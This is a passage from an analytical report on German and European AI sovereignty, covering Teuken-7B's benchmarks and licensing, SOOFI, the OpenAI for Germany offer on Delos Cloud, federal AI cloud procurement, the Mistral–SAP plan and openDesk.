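| Teuken 0.6 (non-commercial) | 57.0 | 59.0 | 66.3 | 57.3 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 56.3 | 57.9 | 53.2 | 57.6 |
| Salamandra 7B | 54.3 | 59.5 | 63.7 | 48.2 | 45.9 |
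| Teuken 0.4 (commercial) | 53.1 | 56.9 | 62.0 | 50.3 | 43.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.7 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 49.1 |

Teuken's narrow lead comes from the smaller languages. Across 15 of them, including Finnish, Greek and Latvian, it scored 55.9 to Llama's 53.8. In the six largest languages it scored below both Llama and Mistral, and even in German it was slightly behind Llama, at 58.8 to 59.1. Teuken trailed Llama by twelve points on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and did badly at maths and programming. OpenGPT-X's *Model Card for Teuken-7B-instruct-commercial-v0.4* says the model is not intended for either maths or programming. Teuken had the lowest rate of toxic output among seven models tested in five languages, after the team filtered adult content out of the last two trillion training tokens.

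A lead of 0.7 points would be small on any test, and these tests are unreliable. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) discusses the suite as an example of machine translation with little or no documented quality control. The comparison also excluded distilled small models, which are trained to imitate a larger model. Excluding them is fair when comparing research teams, but a company choosing a model has no reason to care how it achieved its performance. The version licensed for commercial use ranked below both Llama and Salamandra.

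### Small models in 2026

The 2024 models that competed with Teuken are now also out of date. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 14 dialogue games in 30 languages, including all 24 official EU languages. In one game, a model has to describe a word without using certain forbidden words. Each score is out of 100 and combines how often a model follows the rules with how well it plays.

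In German, Google's Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 (35 billion), which anyone can download, scored 57.9 and 42.5. The two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 90.7 and 85.5. Apertus 1.5 8B, a publicly funded Swiss model and the closest to Teuken in size, scored 16.2. Hakimov and colleagues did not test Teuken, but it is older and slightly smaller than Apertus 1.5, so it would probably also score near the low end. Size alone does not determine the score, since Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, had a lower average score than Gemma.

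### Open weights, closed recipe

Companies may use, change and resell the commercial edition of version 0.4 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A research-only edition scores one to two percent better because the team tuned it partly on datasets that forbid commercial use. Oddly for a project meant to equip European industry, the stronger version 0.6 is licensed for non-commercial use only, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *OpenGPT-X*.

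Blankvoort and Jitsev (2025) examined Teuken for the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are. They concluded that outsiders could not rebuild it. The consortium had not published a training dataset or explained exactly how it reweighted the languages, and several of the sources it listed had dead links or locked pages. Blankvoort and Jitsev also could not find the training code or some details of the tokeniser, which the consortium presented as a main innovation. They consider "open weights" a more accurate description of Teuken than "open source".

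Their most serious point concerns licences. *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (Brandizzi, Abdelwahab et al., 2024) sets out selection rules under which the project would drop any curated dataset whose licence raised problems. Blankvoort and Jitsev nevertheless found restrictive licences among the sources they could check, and could not tell whether that material had gone into the published models. A cautious legal department would want to find out before building a product on Teuken.

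They also called Teuken about as transparent as the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which now looks too harsh. The European Open Source AI Index's current entry, *Teuken*, lists a training script and a peer-reviewed paper, though still no filtered dataset. In the index's June 2026 overview, which ranks models from most to least open, Apertus is fourth and Teuken is 22nd, far above DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral.

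### Who uses it?

There is little public evidence of use, and some of it is discouraging. IONOS, a partner in the project, offered Teuken to its cloud customers from February 2025. In *Teuken 7B*, IONOS rates the model's intelligence as "low", calls its future unclear because the funding had ended, and gives 16 April 2026 as its end of life. It suggests a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters as an alternative. On Hugging Face, the commercial edition had 898 downloads in a month in early 2026. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since a company needs only one copy, but popular models of this size reach hundreds of thousands.

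Teuken is still usable for simple tasks on short texts, such as summarising a letter in Slovenian or extracting names and dates from it, when the data must stay on the machine running the model. Even then, a buyer should first try a newer open-weight model on the same documents.

### Should the state train models at all?

Germany's economics ministry has funded a successor to Teuken-7B. SOOFI (Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models) received €20 million for the period until July 2026 to build an open model with 100 billion parameters, according to heise online's *Soofi*. Deutsche Telekom (2025), which supplied the computing, said SOOFI was meant to replace Teuken.

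The first result, Soofi S, is smaller, with 30 billion parameters. It uses only about 3 billion of them at a time, so it needs less computing power to run. The consortium trained it on 27 trillion tokens, mostly German and English, giving up the wide language coverage that had set Teuken apart. In Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe*, the consortium says the base model equals or beats international models of its size in those two languages. In mid-2026 Soofi was still testing it with industrial partners and had not released it for general use. Deutschlandfunk's *Deutscher KI-Chatbot "Soofi" soll bald an den Start gehen* (2026) reported on 29 July that a chatbot would go online within weeks.

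Supporters usually defend such spending as a way to gain independence. In Saarland Informatics Campus' *Soofi Announces Model for Industrial AI in Europe*, Jörg Bienert of the German AI Association, which coordinates SOOFI, says companies and authorities need an open foundation to avoid depending permanently on individual non-European models. But a downloaded copy of Qwen or Gemma would protect them just as well if access were cut off, as it was to Anthropic's models. Bienert's argument is stronger for future models, because a company that gives its weights away today can stop or attach conditions. Meta's licence already restricts commercial use by services with very many users.

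Private European companies might fill the gap. Mistral has continued to publish the weights of large models in 2026, at no cost to the German taxpayer. But Aleph Alpha shows the risk of relying on such companies. Once Germany's best-known developer of language models, it presented Kolibri, a specialised model for public administration and industry, in October 2026. By then it had agreed with Canada's Cohere to build a transatlantic company for sovereign AI, as Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) notes. Canada is a friendlier partner than most, but the German state has no say in such a deal unless it owns shares or can block the sale. Publicly funded weights, once released, stay available no matter who buys their developer.

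Public projects also train people. In small trials, the Teuken team got better results with a higher learning rate, the setting that controls how strongly a model adjusts at each step. Ali and colleagues admit that the team still used Meta's value for Llama 2 because it had never trained at this scale and feared a failed run. Nicolas Flores-Herr, who helped lead OpenGPT-X, is now technical lead of SOOFI, whose new model has had more than four times as much training data as Teuken. Fourteen million euros is a reasonable price for that experience, provided the people stay and the next project uses it.

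Sceptics can point to Blankvoort and Jitsev, who saw no strong use case for Teuken over other open-weight models, some of which were better even in multilingual work. Public funding is also split among similar projects. Teuken, Salamandra and the EuroLLM family all set out to cover the EU's languages with fewer than ten billion parameters, and each team prepared its own data and tokeniser. *EuroLLM-9B* (2025) reports splitting words about as well as Teuken with a smaller vocabulary. A joint project could have trained one larger model. Researchers whom the Science Media Center asked about a federal deal with Nvidia see Europe's best chance of catching up in specific applications (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, 2026). That would favour adapting existing models to, say, tax law or machine maintenance.

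Public money is most clearly useful for languages that developers of free models neglect. The best open-weight model that Hakimov and colleagues tested in Irish scored 40.5, compared with 84.9 for GPT-5.4. They conclude that near-equal quality across languages is possible, but freely available web text is not enough to achieve it. Teuken relied mainly on such text, and SOOFI has concentrated on German and English. Collecting and licensing good Irish, Maltese and Latvian text would cost little compared with a training run and would help every later model, though American developers could use it too.

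## How sovereign are OpenAI for Germany and the other public-sector deals?

Publicly funded German models lag well behind the leading American ones, so SAP and OpenAI proposed giving public authorities access to OpenAI's models instead. They announced the service, OpenAI for Germany, on 24 September 2025. It would run through SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud, using Microsoft's Azure cloud software. According to OpenAI (2025), it was due to launch in 2026 for governments, administrations and research institutions, which together employ "millions" of people. Early uses would include managing records and analysing administrative data.

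SAP planned to expand Delos Cloud's German data centres to 4,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models. If a million officials used the service, each chip would serve 250 people. That is probably enough for occasional questions and summaries, but less likely to be enough for the AI agents the partners also want to offer, which work through long tasks on their own.

It is unclear whether the service was running by early December 2026, as no report of a launch or a first customer is easy to find. In their announcement, the partners did not say which OpenAI models they would offer or whether OpenAI would install copies of its models on Delos Cloud's machines, though the planned GPUs suggest that it would. If officials' prompts went to OpenAI's own servers instead, most of the protection described below would not apply to them.

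### How Delos Cloud works

Delos Cloud is meant to give German authorities Microsoft's products without giving Microsoft access to their data. In 2020, Delos Cloud and Microsoft began working on a review for the federal government's IT council of whether the whole German administration could use Microsoft's cloud safely. The final contracts followed in 2024, and Delos Cloud's *Erste Souveräne Cloud-Plattform für die deutsche Verwaltung auf der Zielgeraden* (2024) sets out who does what. Delos Cloud owns the data centre equipment and licenses the products to authorities. Arvato Systems, an IT company in the German Bertelsmann group, operates the platform with security-cleared German staff. Microsoft supplies the technology. A central BSI requirement is that all administrative data be processed in Germany, and the platform is supposed to be secure enough for some classified files.

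In Microsoft's ordinary cloud, its engineers can reach the servers remotely, and the software regularly sends back telemetry, technical data about how it is running that can include file names, user names or fragments of text. On Delos Cloud, operations are physically separate from Microsoft and telemetry is controlled, according to adesso, an IT company that helps authorities move to the platform. The BSI sets the security requirements, but it is less clear who checks the outgoing traffic from day to day. In 2024 Delos Cloud promised to meet the BSI's platform requirements in full. DATAGROUP, another reseller, says the platform meets "key requirements" among the BSI's red lines for sovereign clouds.

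A separated network still needs updates, which only Microsoft can write. Microsoft cannot install them directly, so the operator has to bring each patch in and can test it first. Testing will usually catch a patch that crashes the system, but it is much less likely to find a hidden function, because cloud software contains far more code than an outside team could read every month.

Delos Cloud gave no figure in its 2024 announcement for how long the platform could run without updates. The servers would keep running at first, but they would miss the security fixes that Microsoft publishes every month, which attackers study to find holes in unpatched machines. After a few months, an authority might have to disconnect the platform from the internet to keep it safe, and would then lose much of the benefit of a cloud.

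Users also get fewer features than in Microsoft's own cloud. According to Arvato Systems, they initially lack Intune, which manages laptops and phones centrally, and the premium version of a tool for legal searches. The company does not consider the loss of Intune a problem, since authorities rarely introduce it early in a move to Office 365.

### What the crisis agreements cover

In November 2025, Delos Cloud announced two agreements for emergencies. One, with Microsoft, is meant to keep the service running if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud services in Europe. The other is with Bleu, a company that Orange and Capgemini founded to run Microsoft's cloud software for French public bodies. Delos Cloud and Bleu would help each other in "extreme scenarios" such as military conflict or cyberattacks, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running*. Their technical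 teams are still working out how they would do this.

The agreement with Bleu could help if an attack destroyed a German data centre or if Delos Cloud needed more specialists. It would help much less in a dispute with Washington. Bleu runs the same Microsoft software, so an order that stopped updates for one company would probably stop them for the other.

The Microsoft agreement addresses that danger, but a private contract cannot oblige an American company to break American law. The agreement's value therefore depends on what Delos Cloud already has when an order arrives. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if it had to suspend services. With the code, Delos Cloud could in principle write its own security fixes, but it would also need engineers who know the code well, and most of them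 work for Microsoft.

Both agreements concern Microsoft's cloud, and neither company has presented them as covering OpenAI. This is a serious omission because the US order that interrupted Anthropic's models in June 2026 barred access by foreign nationals, regardless of where the servers were. A similar order against OpenAI would apply to nearly every German official, as well as the Arvato staff who run the servers.

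### Still in pilots

Delos Cloud had planned to offer basic Azure services for evaluation in the first half of 2025 and Office 365 in the second half, but customers were still starting pilots in May 2026. BTW Media reports that the State Theatre in Stuttgart began testing Office 365 and some Azure services that month, and that the state theatre in Karlsruhe was also involved. Other pilots include a finance and technology project in North Rhine-Westphalia and one at the Federal Employment Agency, which adesso calls the first official pilot customer. SAP described a security centre in Leipzig as ready, with 80 workplaces and round-the-clock operation, while the data centres were in final preparation for full use.

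The employment agency is a demanding test because it holds sensitive data on millions of people. A theatre is a sensible place to start, but results there reveal little about how well the platform would work for a tax office. The Stuttgart pilot covers office software and general cloud services, so it is not evidence that OpenAI's models work on the platform.

### The federal AI cloud

The federal government has meanwhile bought an AI platform with no American company among the main contractors. On 19 May 2026 the digital ministry (BMDS) signed contracts with T-Systems and the German IT company SVA worth up to €249.6 million before tax over at most four years. Eleven bidders applied and six made offers, according to KIberblick's *KI-Cloud und GovTech* (2026), an analysis of EU tender notices. Google and adesso filed complaints about the procurement but withdrew them.

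The ministry is buying a "platform as a service", which gives authorities GPUs together with tools for building, installing and monitoring AI applications. T-Systems is working with SAP. SVA's partners, according to the companies, are the Karlsruhe software firm Codesphere and STACKIT, the cloud of Lidl's owner, the Schwarz Group. Chizhik (2026) points out in *Germany Stack* that neither group includes an American hyperscaler. Converge Digest reports that the T-Systems platform runs in German data centres.

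One of the first applications will be KIPITZ, an assistant that summarises and translates documents and helps speed up planning approvals. Federal, state and municipal authorities are supposed to share the platform. In T-Systems' *Sovereign AI platform for the German federal government* (2026), digital minister Karsten Wildberger calls it "infrastructure that we control ourselves". That is generous, because the contractors own the infrastructure and the state controls it only through contracts that last at most four years. The platform will cost at most about €62 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the federal administration paid for Microsoft licences in 2025.

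The table compares the two offers, using the layers from the start of the report. It assumes that OpenAI's models would run in Delos Cloud's data centres.

| Layer | OpenAI for Germany | Federal AI cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Location of data | Germany | Germany |
| Ownership of hardware | Delos Cloud, owned by SAP | Deutsche Telekom; STACKIT in SVA's group |
| Operating staff | Arvato Systems, with cleared German staff | Probably the German contractors' own |
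| Software and updates | Microsoft | SAP, Codesphere and others; no full public list |
| AI model | OpenAI, which can withdraw it | Depends on the application; open weights possible |
| Chips | Almost certainly American | Almost certainly American |
| Law | German operator, but US orders can bind Microsoft and OpenAI | No American main contractor, but SAP and Telekom have large US businesses |

The last row is less favourable to the German companies than their advertising suggests. SAP's shares trade in New York, and Deutsche Telekom owns most of T-Mobile US, so both could also receive US orders.

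The federal AI cloud's real advantage is in the software and model rows, because an authority can use the cloud to run an open-weight model that no supplier can switch off. But the published terms don't require authorities to use open-weight models. If they used the platform mainly to call American models over the internet, most of this advantage would disappear.

### Is OpenAI for Germany sovereign in name only?

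Critics call offers like Delos Cloud "sovereignty washing". Germany's Open Source Business Alliance, whose members sell alternatives, has argued that Delos Cloud deepens the dependence on Microsoft, because the lock-in to Microsoft's products stays the same whoever owns the servers. A sovereign label also makes the dependence easier to justify to a parliament. According to figures that Left Party MPs quote in the Bundestag's *Microsoft und die Bundesverwaltung* (2024), federal spending on Microsoft's services and licences had already risen from €74 million in 2017 to €198 million in 2023, by the older of the two counts.

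SAP argues that Germany gains more from using AI than from owning every part of it. "Applied AI is what truly creates value", its chief executive, Christian Klein, said when SAP announced the OpenAI partnership. In August 2026, according to *Digitale Souveränität* (Dobler, 2026), Klein argued that digital sovereignty depends on talent and control of data, not on data centres. This view suits SAP's business, since the company sells software that it can combine with anyone's model. Control of data is also the part of sovereignty that Delos Cloud provides best.

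Some European officials have moved in the same direction. Politico Europe reported in October 2026 that political leaders and technology executives were turning away from the race for the most powerful models because no European model could match the best American or Chinese ones. According to 凤凰网's *德国退出示范项目，因为欧洲“AI独苗”靠不住？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, the new principle was that a tool need not be European as long as people can use it. The European Commission and the Council of the EU both said the focus should shift to applying AI. France's AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, has said complete autonomy in digital services is not feasible for now.

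Delos Cloud gives stored files some protection that Microsoft's ordinary cloud does not, so calling it sovereign "in name only" goes too far. If Microsoft has no access to a public authority's document, it cannot hand it over under a US order. The criticism is much stronger for the AI model, because OpenAI could withdraw it, or the US government could force OpenAI to do so, and no German company could build a replacement from what remained.

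Public agencies need capable tools, but they still have to decide which tasks should depend on them. An official who uses an OpenAI model to draft letters can go back to writing them without it if the service stops. An agency that has redesigned its benefit decisions around the model, and no longer has the staff to make them without it, would face a crisis. OpenAI for Germany could be a reasonable purchase for drafting letters and a poor one for an agency that depends on it this heavily. SAP and OpenAI advertise it for both uses, since they want to build AI agents "directly into existing workflows".

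### A second €250 million contract, with the hyperscalers in it

Three weeks before the federal AI cloud award, another public-sector buyer, GovTech Platforms, signed a cloud contract of almost the same size. It chose the German IT company Bechtle from three bidders on 29 April. The contract runs for two years, with an option for two more, and has a ceiling of €250 million. GovTech Platforms is a subsidiary of GovTech Deutschland, an association that promotes new technology in public administration. The BMDS has been a full member of the association since January 2026.

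Bechtle provides a portal where public projects can order and pay for computing from several suppliers, including STACKIT, Deutsche Telekom's T Cloud Public and Exoscale, but also Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Its users include the health platform MEDI:CUS and the "Deutschlandplattform". The two contracts are easy to confuse, but KIberblick found that they have different buyers and winners. The GovTech contract also isn't specifically for AI.

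A portal with seven suppliers reduces lock-in in procurement, because a project can change cloud providers without a new tender. The project would still have to adapt any software written for Amazon's particular services. Codesphere has a separate GovTech contract, now worth up to €30.8 million, for a layer that runs applications across several clouds and should make such moves easier.

No European purchasing preference yet stops projects from choosing the hyperscalers every time, so how orders are split will matter more than which suppliers are listed. T-Systems head Ferri Abolhassan said that T Cloud Public already matched the large hyperscalers on price and would match their functions by the end of 2026, according to Deutsche Telekom (2026). If he is right, German projects on the portal have little reason to choose Amazon, and their orders would test his claim better than Telekom's own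 comparison.

Municipal IT companies and a working group of the German Informatics Society also criticize GovTech Deutschland for a reason unrelated to American technology, accusing it of building its own platforms alongside the official bodies. Markus Richter, a state secretary at the BMDS, chairs the association's presidium, but the government says that federal employees play no part when the association's subsidiary awards contracts. In 2024, as the federal government's chief information officer, Richter welcomed Delos Cloud as part of a strategy of using several clouds. The federal government has therefore been fairly consistent in buying German and American services side by side, and in practice "sovereignty" often means having more than one supplier.

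### Did Germany withdraw from the Mistral plan?

The most ambitious plan for European AI in public administration has produced no binding contract. At a summit in Berlin in November 2025, Germany and France announced their intention to form a partnership with SAP and Mistral. Their joint statement, BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025), lists four areas of work:

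- administrative software with built-in AI for tasks such as budgeting and personnel;
- automatic sorting of invoices and checks for audits;
- AI agents that help officials draft texts and help citizens find out what they are entitled to;
- joint laboratories and staff training.

The four parties were to sign a binding framework agreement on governance and funding by mid-2026, and authorities would use the first applications between 2026 and 2030. SAP and Mistral also expanded their commercial partnership, which SAP (2025) presented as a way to combine its business software with Mistral's models.

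The framework contract was still unsigned after mid-2026. On 9 October, Die Welt reported that the German government had withdrawn from the deal. According to 凤凰网, a government spokesperson told the newspaper that the government had no current plans to buy from Mistral and that the companies would develop the project independently. The German technology site Hardwareluxx reported that the framework contract had been dropped (Gerke, in *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch*). On 14 October, heise online's *Digitalministerium stellt klar* (2026) reported that the digital ministry had denied any withdrawal and said the cooperation was continuing unchanged.

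The far-right AfD then formally asked the government about the alleged withdrawal and its effect on federal IT purchasing, according to the Bundestag's *KI-Partnerschaft von Mistral und SAP thematisiert* (2026). The government replied that it had never concluded a binding framework agreement and had only signed a letter of intent to explore closer cooperation, as the Bundestag's *Keine Verpflichtung bei KI-Partnerschaft von Mistral und SAP* (2026) reported on 3 December.

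The ministry can therefore deny leaving a contract, because none existed. But its answer plays down what ministers had announced. In 2025 they said the parties "will" sign by mid-2026 and described applications in use by 2030. Calling the plan only an exploration would not help a company that had hired staff because of that promise.

Neither the government nor Mistral explained the delay, so the reasons given in the press are guesses. One is competition from Aleph Alpha and its Canadian partner Cohere, which also want to supply German authorities. Another is the quality of Mistral's models. In autumn 2026, Christian Kroll, who runs the Berlin search engine Ecosia, said the company was leaving Mistral because the available models were a year behind competitors. Ecosia had switched to Mistral from OpenAI only months earlier, and Kroll was now turning to open models, including Chinese ones.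 Mistral's newer Large 4 did well on some tasks but still trailed the leading American and Chinese models overall. Sorting invoices hardly requires the best model, though, so Ecosia's dissatisfaction does not prove that Mistral is unsuitable for that work.

SAP said its cooperation with Mistral was unchanged. It could sell German authorities OpenAI's models through Delos Cloud, Mistral's models through the two companies' partnership, or its own AI platform through the federal AI cloud. This protects SAP if any one plan fails, but authorities would rely on SAP in all three cases.

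### German computing on Nvidia chips, and an open-source office

Deutsche Telekom has built more AI computing capacity for industry than SAP promised for the OpenAI for Germany project. Its Industrial AI Cloud opened in Munich in February 2026 with nearly 10,000 Nvidia GPUs. Manufacturers can use it to simulate factories or train robots, and the SOOFI consortium rented capacity there to train its language model. Telekom operates the site and SAP contributes software, so German customers can keep their designs away from American cloud companies. They still depend on Nvidia for the chips, the drivers and much of the software needed to use them.

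openDesk goes furthest in replacing American software. It is an office suite from ZenDiS, a federally owned company for digital sovereignty, and it combines existing open-source programs for documents, email, chat and video calls. Authorities have been able to use it since October 2024, and many federal and state bodies do so in their daily work, according to a government answer published by the Bundestag. The International Criminal Court also decided in 2025 to switch to openDesk from Microsoft, after its prosecutor lost access to an email account.

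In October 2026, Gerke reported in *OpenDesk erhält agentische KI* that the federal government was trying out AI agents in openDesk. The trial could remove one of the main reasons for choosing Microsoft, the Copilot assistant built into Office. With open-source office software and an open-weight model, an authority could run the whole service on the federal AI cloud and change any supplier except the chipmaker without losing its tools. This depends on the agents working well enough with smaller models, which the trial has not yet shown.

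openDesk also has to win over officials who know little else. The government had planned a broad roll-out from 2025, but in April 2026 the Bundesregierung was answering a question in which Left Party MPs put the share of German administrative staff who work with Microsoft products every day at 96 percent.
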